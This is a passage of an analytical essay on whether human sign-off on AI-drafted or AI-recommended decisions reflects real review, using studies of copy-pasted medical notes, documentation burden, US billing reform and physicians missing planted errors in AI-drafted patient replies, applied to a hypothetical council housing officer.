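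The AI reviewer's tick should be more reliable than the nurse's in one way. The nurse ticks on behalf of a whole team and may not have heard what the anaesthetist said, whereas the housing officer knows whether they opened the payslip. This rules out honest mistakes, but the officer may still tick the box in haste. The officer also works alone, while colleagues in an operating theatre could at least notice that nobody had introduced themselves.

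Berdahl and colleagues' table suggests a different weakness. The residents skipped examinations selectively, and the patient's complaint was a good guide to which ones they could skip. A reviewer of AI output will also be selective, since nobody rereads an entire file when one tick marks all of it as reviewed, but the reviewer's guide is often the AI's own output. The housing system flags a gap in March, so the officer looks at March. If the system has also missed a dependent child, nothing directs the officer to the page that mentions the child, yet the statement "I have reviewed this case" records that page as reviewed too.

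Splitting the single tick into ten may not help much. The Copenhagen list had 28 items, and the nurses appear to have ticked many of them in blocks. Separate items do let a reviewer leave some blank, and van Klei and colleagues' result suggests that blanks can be informative, but managers tend to treat them as a fault. If the council's software requires every box to be ticked before a case can be closed, there will be no blanks that might show which checks the officers were skipping.

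The council would then have the same problem as Ontario. If it found after a year that reviewed decisions were no more accurate than the AI's recommendations alone, it could not tell whether its officers had studied the cases without improving on the recommendations, or had hardly studied them at all. If they had studied the cases, the council would have a reason to change their training or drop the review. If they had hardly done so, it would have a reason to give them more time.

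## Text copied from earlier records

A careful reader can recognise a macro as stock text because it contains nothing about the patient. Copy-forward, which means carrying text from an earlier record into a new one with or without updating it, is harder to recognise because the text usually began as somebody's real observation. It includes names, doses and odd details that a reader would take as signs that the doctor had looked at this patient, but the observation may be from an earlier day or a different doctor.

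Copying text from earlier records weakens case-specific content, which is the best evidence of review that a record can contain. After one person has looked at a case and described it, anyone can reuse the same words under a new date and signature.

### One observation, many signatures

*Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) describes a 77-year-old woman who entered a teaching hospital with dehydration after chemotherapy. She had had a blood clot in her lung years earlier, so the junior doctor who admitted her ended the note with a plan to give heparin, a drug that prevents clots. Nobody ordered the drug, and when another team took over the next day, its junior doctor pasted the plan into a new note. The same text went into her chart on four consecutive days, and a resident and the supervising doctor both signed it. She went home without receiving any heparin and returned two days later with a clot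 in her lung.

A reader of that chart would have seen several signed notes that agreed about the heparin. Suppose a doctor is four times as likely to record heparin when the patient is getting it as when she is not (the figure is invented). If five doctors each checked the drug chart independently and recorded heparin, their entries would have a combined likelihood ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024. One doctor's entry and four unchecked copies of it have a ratio of 4, the same as the original alone.

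Copying can also hide a change in a patient's condition. *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, published by PSNet, a patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the case of a 38-year-old man who had crashed his motorcycle. In his doctors' notes for days 5 to 10, the software had filled in identical examination findings from earlier notes, including "moves all extremities". On day 9 a nurse wrote that he could not move his legs. A scan on day 13 showed a large bleed pressing on his spinal cord, and he left hospital almost completely paralysed below the base of the neck.

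The doctors may have skipped the examinations, or they may have examined him and not updated the text. Their notes would look the same either way. They may also never have seen the nurse's entry. PSNet cites research in which doctors opened fewer than 20% of nurses' notes.

An error repeated by several authors can last for years. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2017) mentions a chart in which doctors from several departments repeated the same wrong reference to a gastroenterologist for seven years. In another PSNet case, a man's chart included his wife's caesarean section and hysterectomy for several years, until he asked for a copy of his records and a doctor new to the practice found the mistake. Copying can also pass one author's bias about a patient on to later notes, as two residents interviewed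 for *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* pointed out.

Even readers who notice an error may leave it there. Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, spent about 100 hours watching surgical teams at an American teaching hospital. One surgeon told them about a note in which a wound had been "closed with staples". The surgeon never uses staples on skin and knew that this was false and came from an earlier note, but did not correct it or tell the author. In another case, a resident had correctly recorded in one part of a note that a patient's feeding tube was out, but text copied from the day before still listed it as in place.

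### How much of a chart is repeated

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined all the notes that staff at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. The 104 million notes covered nearly two million patients and contained about 33 billion words, 50.1% of which repeated earlier text about the same patient. Of the repeated text, 54.1% came from the author's own earlier text and 45.9% from other people's notes.

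For that split, Steinkamp and colleagues treated the most recent note containing the words as the source, which may not be where the words first appeared. If one doctor writes a sentence, a second copies it and the first then copies it back, the last copy counts as copied from the second doctor. The split therefore cannot identify who made the original judgment.

The share of repeated text rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Part of that rise is probably due to the method, because the collection began in January 2015 and notes from the first year had few earlier notes to match. But repetition seems to have grown elsewhere too. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of nearly three million outpatient notes in which the median share of redundant text rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018.

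These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers count as repetition. *CARE* (2026), a paper on automatically summarising medical notes, counts a sentence as repeated if it shares nearly all its words with an earlier sentence from the same hospital stay. Zhang and colleagues instead used a language model to look for sentences that add nothing clinically new.

| What counts as repeated | Notes examined | Result |
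|---|---|---|
| Ten words in a row from earlier text on the same patient (Steinkamp and colleagues) | 104 million notes of all kinds | 50.1% of words |
| A sentence that nearly matches an earlier one from the same stay (*CARE*) | 500 hospital stays | 19.9% of sentences |
| A sentence without new clinical information (Zhang and colleagues) | About 136,000 notes on transplant patients | 64% of sentences |
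| At least 40 words in a row from another note (earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues) | About 167,000 notes on US veterans | 9% of notes |

The patients and hospitals also differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of the rule. *CARE* comes closer because it applies stricter and looser versions of one rule to the same notes. The repeated share ranged from 16.5% for exact copies to 23.9% for the loosest match.

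### Matching ten words at a time

Steinkamp and colleagues' software checks every run of ten consecutive words in each note. If the same run appears in an earlier note on that patient, or earlier in the same note, the software marks all ten words as repeated. The researchers chose ten because two authors seldom write the same ten words in a row by chance.

Suppose the housing officer reviews the same claimant two months in a row. In March the officer writes: "Payroll data show income above the limit for March. I checked the payslips and found no excluded payments. I agree with the recommendation to refuse." In April the officer pastes this text and changes "March" to "April".

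The April entry has 25 words and therefore 16 ten-word windows. Nine windows include the word "April" and match nothing. The other seven match and together cover the last 16 words, so the software scores the entry as 64% repeated. The officer also copied eight words of the opening sentence, but the software counts them as new because the run is shorter than ten words.

If the officer also changes "no excluded payments" to "zero excluded payments", every ten-word window includes either "April" or "zero". The score drops to 0%, although 23 of the 25 words are the same as in March. A paraphrase of the whole entry would also score 0%. An entry that says only "Reviewed and agreed" would score 0%, as if it were entirely original, even if the officer wrote it in a thousand files, because it has fewer than ten words.

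The method can also make good work look suspicious. The officer may have opened the April payslips, found nothing to exclude, and pasted the old sentence because it was still true. The entry would still score 64%, because the software compares only wording.

Matching text by meaning is of limited help. Zhang and colleagues had four medical students mark the new information in hospital notes, and the students agreed 68% of the time. A resident settled their disagreements to produce a reference version. Measured against that version, the best software found 87% of the new information, but only 62% of what it flagged was new. Giving the software data on related terms, such as "heart" and "cardiac", made little difference.

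Cahoon and colleagues built a tool that removes template text and all but the first copy of repeated passages from patients' charts, partly by using the charting software's records of where text came from. It removed 47.3% of the text in the charts of 1,000 patients. In tests on two other groups of patients, AI models extracted facts such as existing illnesses from the shortened charts about as accurately as from the full ones. The repeated text had added almost nothing for that purpose, as one would expect if few of the people who repeated it had checked anything afresh.

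### Errors in copied intensive-care notes

The most detailed recent evidence on errors in copied text comes from a medical intensive care unit at Oregon Health & Science University. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60,127 daily notes from 2017 to 2022. The charting software records the origin of every character, so the researchers did not have to infer copying from similar wording. They counted text as copied if the note's author had selected it elsewhere in the chart and pasted it.

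Copied text rose from 42% to 56% of residents' notes over the period, while text that residents typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. Templates supplied most of the rest. Residents typed a smaller share on days when they had more notes to write. The supervising doctors wrote much shorter notes, and their use of copied text did not change significantly.

One researcher then checked copied text by hand in a random sample of 180 resident notes from 2022, leaving out seven because the patient had left the unit that day. The software highlighted the copied passages and hid everything else. The researcher compared each passage with drug records, test results, scan reports and signed orders from the 24 hours before the author last revised the note. The researcher found 521 errors, and 149 of the remaining 173 notes (86%) had at least one.

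| Type of error | Meaning | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something happened, but the note leaves it out | An antibiotic is on order but missing from the plan | 320 (61%) |
| Commission | The note describes something other than what happened | A drug is "on hold" in the note, but the patient is still receiving it | 143 (28%) |
| Temporal | The note describes a situation that has since changed | A heart drug is being stopped in the note, but doctors have restarted it | 58 (11%) |

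Of the 521 errors, 86 were in the safety checklist, a part of the note that covers daily precautions such as feeding and preventing blood clots. The checklist is supposed to make someone reconsider these precautions each day, but a resident can complete it without doing so by pasting in yesterday's answers.

Nearly half the notes contained text by another author. In 18 of them, someone else had written the whole physical examination. The doctor who pasted it may have examined the patient and found nothing different, but a reader could not tell that from the pasted text.

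Only temporal errors became more common as the share of copied text rose. The correlation was 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two always rise together. Temporal errors also became slightly more common the longer a patient had been in hospital. Both results fit the explanation that pasted text goes out of date.

The correlation is weak, though, and may partly result from the method. The researcher looked for errors only in copied text, so there were more chances to find them in notes with more copied text. Grattan and colleagues also tested each type of error against several features of the notes, which makes a chance finding more likely.

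Copying may also have contributed to the other 463 errors, but the study can't show whether it did, because every note in the sample contained copied text, leaving no copy-free notes for comparison. Typing might not have prevented these errors, since a doctor who writes a plan from scratch can also forget an antibiotic. The line between the types of error is also unclear. One resident's note included "No new imaging", pasted from two days earlier, although the patient had since had two X-rays. Grattan and colleagues counted this as an error of commission, but the sentence was presumably true when first written. If they classified other outdated statements the same way, the count of 58 for outdated text is too low.

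The study did not assess the clinical significance of the errors, some of which may have been harmless. A single reviewer made all the judgments. The reviewer could not check some statements, such as how the patient felt that day, so the true number of errors may be higher.

### The case for copying

Much of what doctors write about a patient stays true, such as the fact that she had her appendix out in 1998, and nothing is gained when each doctor rewords it. For *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (Corby, Ash and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the same Oregon university interviewed 22 clinicians and students about copying. The interviewees valued it for saving time and for keeping a team informed about patients with long hospital stays. Some said it made notes more accurate, because pasting a radiologist's report avoids retyping mistakes.

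All of them also said that copying can introduce or spread errors. One called copying "a survival mechanism", and several called it a "necessary evil". They had volunteered after an earlier survey, while the institution was discussing whether to restrict copying, so they may have held stronger views than their colleagues. Still, their ambivalence suggests that copying isn't just laziness.

Steinkamp and colleagues blame how charting software works. It requires a new document for every visit, or every day of a hospital stay, and usually a separate one for each author. A doctor who wants an important fact to remain visible has to copy it into the latest note, because few colleagues have time to read the old ones. They therefore see copying as a rational response and recommend a shared document that clinicians update in place, with a history of changes. Steinkamp and colleagues may have a commercial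 interest in this advice, since the paper lists affiliations with two health-technology companies, but their argument does not depend on any particular product.

They also warn that a ban could scatter information across many short notes. They measured this by calculating how many notes someone would have to open to read 500 new words. Notes of telephone calls contain little repetition but average only 42 new words each, so a reader would need about twelve. Doctors' admission notes average 798 new words, so a reader would need less than one.

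Grattan and colleagues cite earlier research in which a ban on copying text reduced hospital readmissions, but they add that bans have not proved a lasting solution. Corby and colleagues consider a ban unworkable because clinicians rely so heavily on copying. Some of their interviewees preferred to keep the function but mark copied text, for example with quotation marks, a different typeface or the original author's name.

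Hersh's compromise is to allow copying of established history, ideally with its source, but not of recent findings that are likely to change, such as a physical examination. PSNet's commentary is a little more permissive and accepts copied examinations for stable patients if the doctor checks the text before signing. But it also notes that checking a pasted block may take longer than writing a new entry. If so, people who follow a "copy, but check" rule lose the time that copying was supposed to save.

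### Identical reasons in AI review files

The defence of copying applies to only part of an AI review file. "The claimant has two children" can remain true from one month to the next without anyone checking it. But "I checked the payslips" reports something the officer did, so it is false if the officer pastes it in April without opening the April payslips, even if they contain nothing unusual. The council can reasonably let officers carry facts forward with a date and a source, but a statement that they reviewed something has to be new each time.

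Copying between claimants is harder to judge. People in the same situation should get the same decision for the same reason, so a careful officer will produce many files with similar wording. Suppose 40 refusals all include the sentence "I checked the payslips and found no excluded payments". If none of the payslips shows holiday pay or any other excluded payment, the officer may have checked all 40 or none. If three of them do show holiday pay, the officer either didn't check those three or checked them badly. An auditor can use duplication to choose which files to open, but can only tell whether the reasons fit the cases by checking the payslips.

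A low rate of copying would not prove that a person had properly reviewed the records either. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less copied text in emergency notes that doctors produced with AI help, but warns against mistaking this specificity for verified quality.

Canadian courts have reviewed visa decisions that repeat the same reasons. Canadian immigration officers use a processing tool called Chinook. According to the Federal Court, part of it offers pre-generated reasons for refusal that officers can adapt to the applicant. One applicant argued in Federal Court that probably no human had decided his case, citing boilerplate wording and three file entries with the same time, 4:47:48 pm. The government replied that boilerplate is not an error if the reasons are intelligible and set out a reasonable path to the decision. In another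 case, the Federal Court (2025) called an officer's reasons for refusing a work permit "rather boilerplate" but still dismissed the applicant's challenge.

The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains that to overturn a decision, applicants must show how the Chinook tool affected their own case, not just speculate about it. Cases are harder when the reasons suggest that the officer did not engage with the application, but even then the court mainly considers whether the reasons are sound. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2024 case in which the judge held that an officer's working notes are evidence of the officer's thinking, but that this thinking is at most marginally relevant to assessing the reasons. An auditor checking whether anyone deliberated would still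 want those notes.

After a 30-day trial over a baby's brain damage, a Canadian judge found a hospital, a nurse and three doctors liable for about $4 million. The judge had copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the winning side's written argument, without acknowledgement, according to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013). An appeal court ordered a new trial. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, holding in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013) that copying is a reason to set a judgment aside only if it would persuade a reasonable, informed observer that the judge had not considered the case and decided it independently.

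The court found signs that this judge had thought about the case. He had written some paragraphs himself, rejected some claims from the side he was copying, and changed the amount of damages it had asked for. The closest equivalent in a housing file would be a place where the officer's reasons differ from the AI's recommendation or add to it.

The court also began with a strong presumption that judges do their duty. An auditor has no comparable reason to presume that an officer who has hundreds of files and can paste in text examined each one. Even in *Cojocaru*, evidence of independent thought did not mean that the copied conclusions were right. The Supreme Court upheld the finding against one doctor but dismissed the claims against the other four defendants.

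## The time that documentation takes from review

Clinicians who copy text say it saves time, and record-keeping does take up much of their day. Researchers use the term "documentation burden" for the time and effort that required records take from other work. The trade-off is more direct for someone who reviews AI decisions than for a doctor, because each minute of writing comes out of the few minutes available for the case.

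### Measuring the burden

*Measuring Documentation Burden in Healthcare* (Wang, West and colleagues, 2024) found 135 studies that set out to measure this burden, using 11 categories of measures. Most of the studies relied on audit logs, and few involved watching people work. Only 8% to about 30% of them, depending on the test of validity, gave adequate evidence that they were measuring burden.

In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, 2026), an observer followed 20 emergency physicians at a Los Angeles hospital through one day shift each and timed every change of task. The physicians spent a median of 34.1% of the shift at the computer and 26.9% with patients. Logs showed another 1.3 hours of computer work after the shift. Including that work, the physicians used a computer for about 30 minutes per scheduled hour. The data are from 2019, before the US relaxed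 its billing rules for emergency notes.

An observer can see work that the software does not record, but this observer waited outside patients' rooms and counted all the time inside as patient care, even if the physician was typing. Computer time also included looking up results and ordering drugs, so it overstates the time physicians spent writing.

Audit logs cover everyone at all hours, but they record only actions in the software. Henreid treated a physician as inactive if more than 59 seconds passed between two actions. By that rule, a physician who reads a scan report for three minutes without clicking counts as inactive. Audit logs can therefore undercount the time people spend reviewing AI decisions, since most of that work is careful reading.

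Many researchers treat after-hours work as a sign of overload, but they disagree about when after-hours work starts. Wang and colleagues describe one study that counted from 7 pm on clinic days and another that counted from 5 pm. *After-Hours Use of the Electronic Health Record Among Medical and Surgical Specialists*, published in 2026, applied two common definitions to the same 71 specialists in Edmonton, Canada. One definition gave 24 to 40 minutes a day, depending on the group, and the other gave 32 to 55.

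Surveys can capture mental effort, which logs and observers miss. Clinicians surveyed for *A Preliminary Conceptual Framework of Clinical Documentation Burden* (Doherty, Kazley and colleagues, 2025) reported spending an average of 3.1 hours a shift writing notes. But only 61 of the 153 people who opened the survey link answered all 111 questions, and the busiest clinicians may well have given up.

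Even two log studies can produce very different figures. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2023), which covered 18,392 physicians across the US, found that family doctors spent less than six minutes per visit on notes. *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2025), a study at one San Francisco medical centre, found that primary care physicians spent about 31 minutes. The studies covered different physicians and software, and they also counted time differently. The national study counted only time with frequent typing or clicking, while the San Francisco study counted from the first keystroke until the physician saved the note, minus long pauses.

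Trends within one data source are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between sources, and recent trends are mostly upward. *National trends in oncology specialists' EHR inbox work, 2019-2022* (2025) found that cancer specialists' time in the charting software rose from 400 to 465 minutes a week. *Differences in physician electronic health record use by telemedicine intensity* (2025) found that, after the Covid-19 pandemic began, documentation time per eight scheduled hours was 15% higher at one academic centre and 22% higher at another.

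### How requirements pile up

A single medical note serves several official purposes, each of which can justify adding another field. In slides that accompany Apathy (2022) in *Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes*, the family physician Megan Adamson lists billing, communication with colleagues, patients and insurers, legal protection, and quality reporting.

The surgeons Lee and colleagues interviewed mostly blamed billing. One had built the department's note templates to satisfy every financial and legal requirement, including a rule that a skin examination counts only if the note lists skin as a separate body system. Another said the hospital's billing staff wanted surgeons to record how deep they had cut when removing dead tissue. The surgeon was fairly sure no rule required this, but leaving it out brought more messages from the billing staff.

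This also explains an odd result in Doherty and colleagues' survey, where clinicians ranked billing and coding as the least burdensome of six tasks and writing notes as the most. Choosing a billing code takes little time, but writing a note that supports it takes much more.

It is easier to add a field to a form than to remove one, because people rarely have to fill in the fields they add and may be blamed for removing one that an auditor later asks for. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* describes the changes of January 2023 as the first big shift in documentation rules for US emergency departments since 1995. Henreid points out that hospitals still had a financial reason to want long notes after the changes, because payment now depended on how fully physicians described their reasoning.

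Documentation also takes time from whoever reads it next. *Call me Dr Ishmael* counted the words already on file when patients arrived at an emergency department. The median rose from 1,735 words in 2006 to 58,662 in 2022. At 250 words a minute, a file of the 2022 median length would take almost four hours to read.

An AI review form could grow in the same way. The council's lawyers might ask for an attestation, its data protection officer for a list of the documents consulted, its quality team for a confidence rating, and its managers for a reason code and two more boxes. If each of the six fields takes 15 seconds to fill in, the whole form takes 90 seconds.

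### Four minutes a case

Suppose a housing officer has 360 minutes a day to review 90 AI recommendations, or four minutes each. If the record of each review takes 90 seconds to complete, the officer has two and a half minutes to review the claim itself. If the council doubles the time spent on the record to three minutes, hoping for better evidence of review, the officer has only one minute for the claim, 60% less than before.

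| Arrangement | Minutes per reviewed case | Minutes for the record | Minutes left for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer, all 90 cases, short record | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| One officer, all 90 cases, long record | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Two officers, all 90 cases, long record | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| One officer, a random 30 cases, long record | 12 | 3 | 9 |

To keep the long record and still spend two and a half minutes on each claim, the council would need 495 minutes of work a day, or 37.5% more staff time. If it hires nobody, a conscientious officer will have to work an extra two hours and 15 minutes a day, much as the emergency physicians finished their charts after their shifts. A less conscientious officer will spend less time reviewing claims in order to finish on time, and the two officers' records may look the same.

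Cutting the record would not always free enough time for review. If checking a claim against the payslips takes six minutes, checking 90 cases takes 540 minutes, or the time of one and a half officers, without any writing. Adding the long record raises that to two and a quarter officers.

Sampling gives the officer nine minutes for each case in the sample, but 60 claimants get no human review. Under the UK regulator's draft guidance, their decisions would count as solely automated. Sampling also may not correct more errors than reviewing every case. If the sample is a random third of the cases, it corrects more only if the officer catches more than three times as large a share of errors in nine minutes as in one. The council could improve its chances of correcting more errors by choosing the cases most likely to be wrong, if it knows which they are. A random sample is better for estimating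 how often the AI errs.

The arithmetic treats writing and reviewing as separate activities, although writing a reason may itself help the officer think. An officer who inserts a stock sentence in five seconds has almost the full four minutes for the payslips, while a colleague who spends three minutes writing a detailed entry has one. Auditors may therefore find less detailed records for the more careful reviews.

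### What happened when the US dropped a requirement

Shortening the required record seems the easiest remedy, and the US has tried it on a large scale. Doctors there bill office visits at different levels, with higher fees for more complex visits. The level used to depend partly on how much of the patient's history and examination the note contained. On 1 January 2021, CMS, which runs Medicare, and the American Medical Association (AMA) dropped those elements from the calculation. The level now depends on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or on the time spent. If the old rule made notes long, they should have become shorter after the change.

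Until April 2021, Apathy followed 303,547 clinicians who used software from Epic, the leading US vendor. Billing changed at once, so these organisations clearly knew about the new rule. Dermatologists, for example, raised the share of visits they billed at the second-highest level from 22% to 34%, according to a blog post on the study from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. But average note length and the time clinicians spent writing did not change.

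Four months may have been too short for notes to change. A family physician wrote for the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) that the reform had at first seemed too good to be true. Fearing audits, the physician left the notes much as they were for the first few months and then gradually trimmed them.

Later studies found that physicians saved some time, but notes did not generally get shorter. In Maisel and colleagues' national study, physicians in four specialities spent 6.6 to 16.2 seconds less per visit on notes a year after the reform. CMS had predicted a saving of 19 seconds, and documentation time was already falling slightly before the rule changed. *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain 'Bloated'* (Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.7 billion notes for Epic's research arm. Between May 2020 and April 2023, the average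 note grew by 8.1%, while the time spent writing it fell from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes. About 40% of clinicians did shorten their notes, so it was possible to do so.

Notes can get shorter while taking longer to write, or the reverse, because length and writing time depend on different kinds of text. *I had not time to make it shorter* (2023) examined physicians who had reduced either the length of their notes or the time they spent on them. Those who shortened their notes had mainly cut copied and template text, which takes seconds to insert. Those who saved time had typed less and relied more on text from other team members. A council that trims its stock wording will therefore get tidier files, but its officers will gain little time for review.

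Much of the old habit seems to persist through software templates. A template written for the old rule keeps inserting a full list of body systems until somebody edits it. When hospitals on three campuses replaced their templates for general medical wards, notes became 40% shorter on average, according to *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation*. Another academic centre designed new templates for the 2021 reform but let doctors ignore them. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record-Based Intervention on Documentation Practices* found no significant change in note length overall at that centre. The most common reason doctors didn't use the main new template was that they preferred their own.

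The reform may still have made the work feel lighter. In Maisel and colleagues' San Francisco study, 84% of primary care physicians said they spent less time and effort on the list of symptoms. Logged time fell by only about one minute per visit, from 31.55 to 30.39 minutes, and the physicians who reported the most relief were not the ones whose logged time had fallen most. An AMA editorial had already argued that note length and logged time are imperfect measures of burden, according to Medical Xpress' *New AMA billing guidelines may not yet ease burden of EHR time* (2022). That is fair, since complying with a complicated rule takes thought as well as typing. But physicians were asked how much the reform had changed their work, which encourages them to credit it. The AMA, which helped design the reform, also paid for the study.

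So the practice largely continued after the rule changed, at least for the first two years. Habit was only part of the explanation, because lawsuits, insurers' demands and quality reports could still be reasons to keep the text. The rule also changed for everyone on the same day, in the middle of a pandemic, so researchers had no comparison group.

### Does lack of time empty the record?

Most of the evidence that overwork turns review into a formality is correlational. Grattan and colleagues, for example, found that residents typed a smaller share of their notes on busy days. Wang and colleagues cite an emergency department study in which each extra minute of documentation was associated with 0.48 fewer minutes of teaching, which suggests that keeping records displaces other work. But busy days also differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as how ill the patients are and who is on duty.

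Lee and colleagues' fieldwork shows how the change might happen. They divided surgical staff into "active editors", who corrected notes and wrote their own summaries, and "passive acceptors", who relied on templates and standard attestations. Active editors behaved more like passive acceptors on busy shifts, but also with routine cases, and senior surgeons tended to be more passive than junior ones. One nurse practitioner put more care into presenting patients aloud than into the written note, which "nobody is going to read" in full.

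That remark suggests a rival explanation, that people skip entries they think are pointless even when they have time. This fits the results from Copenhagen and from Berdahl and colleagues better than overwork does. The surgical teams skipped introductions, which take only seconds, and the emergency residents mainly skipped examinations unrelated to the patient's complaint. Time pressure may have led both groups to skip steps, but how useful each step seemed explains which ones they skipped.

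Doherty and colleagues' survey suggests that finding a task too demanding and finding it unnecessary are at least partly separate problems. On a six-point scale, clinicians mostly agreed that their most burdensome task took too much mental effort (an average of 4.4), but they leaned towards disagreeing that it felt unnecessary (3.0). The survey did not cover whether they cut corners on it.

The closest thing to an experiment is *Back to Babies* (Patel, Rose and Webber, 2024), which compared notes from a neonatal intensive care unit in Indianapolis before and after a redesign. Before the redesign, nurse practitioners and other non-physician staff wrote the daily note, and the supervising doctor added a statement and signed it. Some doctors just inserted a saved statement. After the redesign, the doctor wrote the whole note. The doctors' average contribution grew from 149 to 191 words, yet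 they signed the notes about two hours earlier in the day, mainly because they no longer had to wait for a colleague's draft.

Those doctors evidently had time to write more than a stock sentence once the note was their own. This is only modest evidence that lack of time was not the whole explanation, because the unit introduced new software and training at the same time, and the new template's headings added to the word count. Patel and colleagues also did not check whether the doctors examined the babies more carefully.

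None of these studies assigned workloads at random, which the council could do fairly easily. It could randomly assign officers 90 cases in some weeks and 45 in others. The form would include one field they consider useful, such as the reason for counting a payment as income, and one they consider pointless, such as a restatement of the AI's recommendation. If officers use stock text because they lack time, both fields should contain less of it in the lighter weeks, and hiring more officers would help. If they use it because a field seems pointless, the second field should remain full of stock text at either workload, and the council would do better to delete that field.

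## Signing text that an AI has drafted

If record-keeping takes up the time meant for review, one option is to have software draft the records. Many American hospitals and clinics now give clinicians AI tools that draft visit notes and replies to patients. More than 100 health systems use generative AI for patient messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Clinicians type less with these tools, but they have to check text they did not write before they sign it.

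### From draft to signature

The tools that draft visit notes are called ambient scribes because they work from the consultation itself instead of dictation. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how they work. A microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop picks up the conversation, speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note. Each stage works only from the previous stage's output, so if a doctor feels a swelling and doesn't mention it aloud, the draft will leave it out.

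Message tools are simpler. When a patient writes to the practice through its online portal, a draft reply appears with the message. The clinician can send the draft as it is, edit it, or write a new reply.

The clinician who signs or sends an AI-drafted text is responsible for all of it. A clinician who reads every line and finds nothing to change signs the same unedited draft as one who reads none of it. Unlike text from a macro, the draft includes this patient's symptoms, drugs and test results before any clinician has looked at it.

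### Planted errors in patient messages

In a study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check such drafts. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edited the replies as they saw fit, and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

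One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's illness as a stomach bug when the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed each error, and the average physician missed two-thirds of the errors, so the miss rates for the four errors must have been close together. Only five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis, Medical Economics reports, and only one corrected all four drafts. The physicians were no better at noticing that a child was in danger than at noticing a misspelled drug, whereas the emergency residents in Berdahl and colleagues' study had at least done the examinations that mattered most to the patient.

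Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. If 13 physicians missed an error and eight of them sent the draft unedited, the other five edited it without fixing the error. The seven who caught the error also edited the draft, so an edit would have a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 5/13, or 2.6, as evidence that the physician caught the error. An edit would be far better evidence than a standard attestation, but five of the 12 edited replies would still contain the error.

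In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

The study was small and used a simulated inbox. The physicians may have been less careful than usual because no patient could be harmed, or more careful because they had no patients waiting. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. They also had a draft to edit for every message, whereas in practice clinicians mostly ignore the drafts.

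*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians in several live systems used between 12% and 36% of drafts. In one of those systems, only 2.6% of drafts were used with few or no edits. That figure is reassuring, but clinicians did not necessarily read and reject the rest. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that the software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

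The drafts have not freed much time for checking either. In one trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying. In another pilot, clinicians reported a lighter workload, but their reading and writing times did not change.

### A study in which review removed most errors

In *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about human checks. They write that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures are the percentages of notes with at least one error that could plausibly affect the patient's care, billing or a lawsuit, and come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018).

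Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health organisations had dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. To find the errors, the researchers replayed the recordings at different speeds and made their own transcripts.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error (of 217) | Clinically significant errors |
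|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition only | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists therefore removed 427 of the 447 errors whose removal O'Kane and colleagues credit to human review. Correcting text was their whole job, and they could compare it with the recording. The physicians had other work to do but still removed about half of the errors that reached them. This was a better result than in the message study, perhaps because the physicians were checking their own words.

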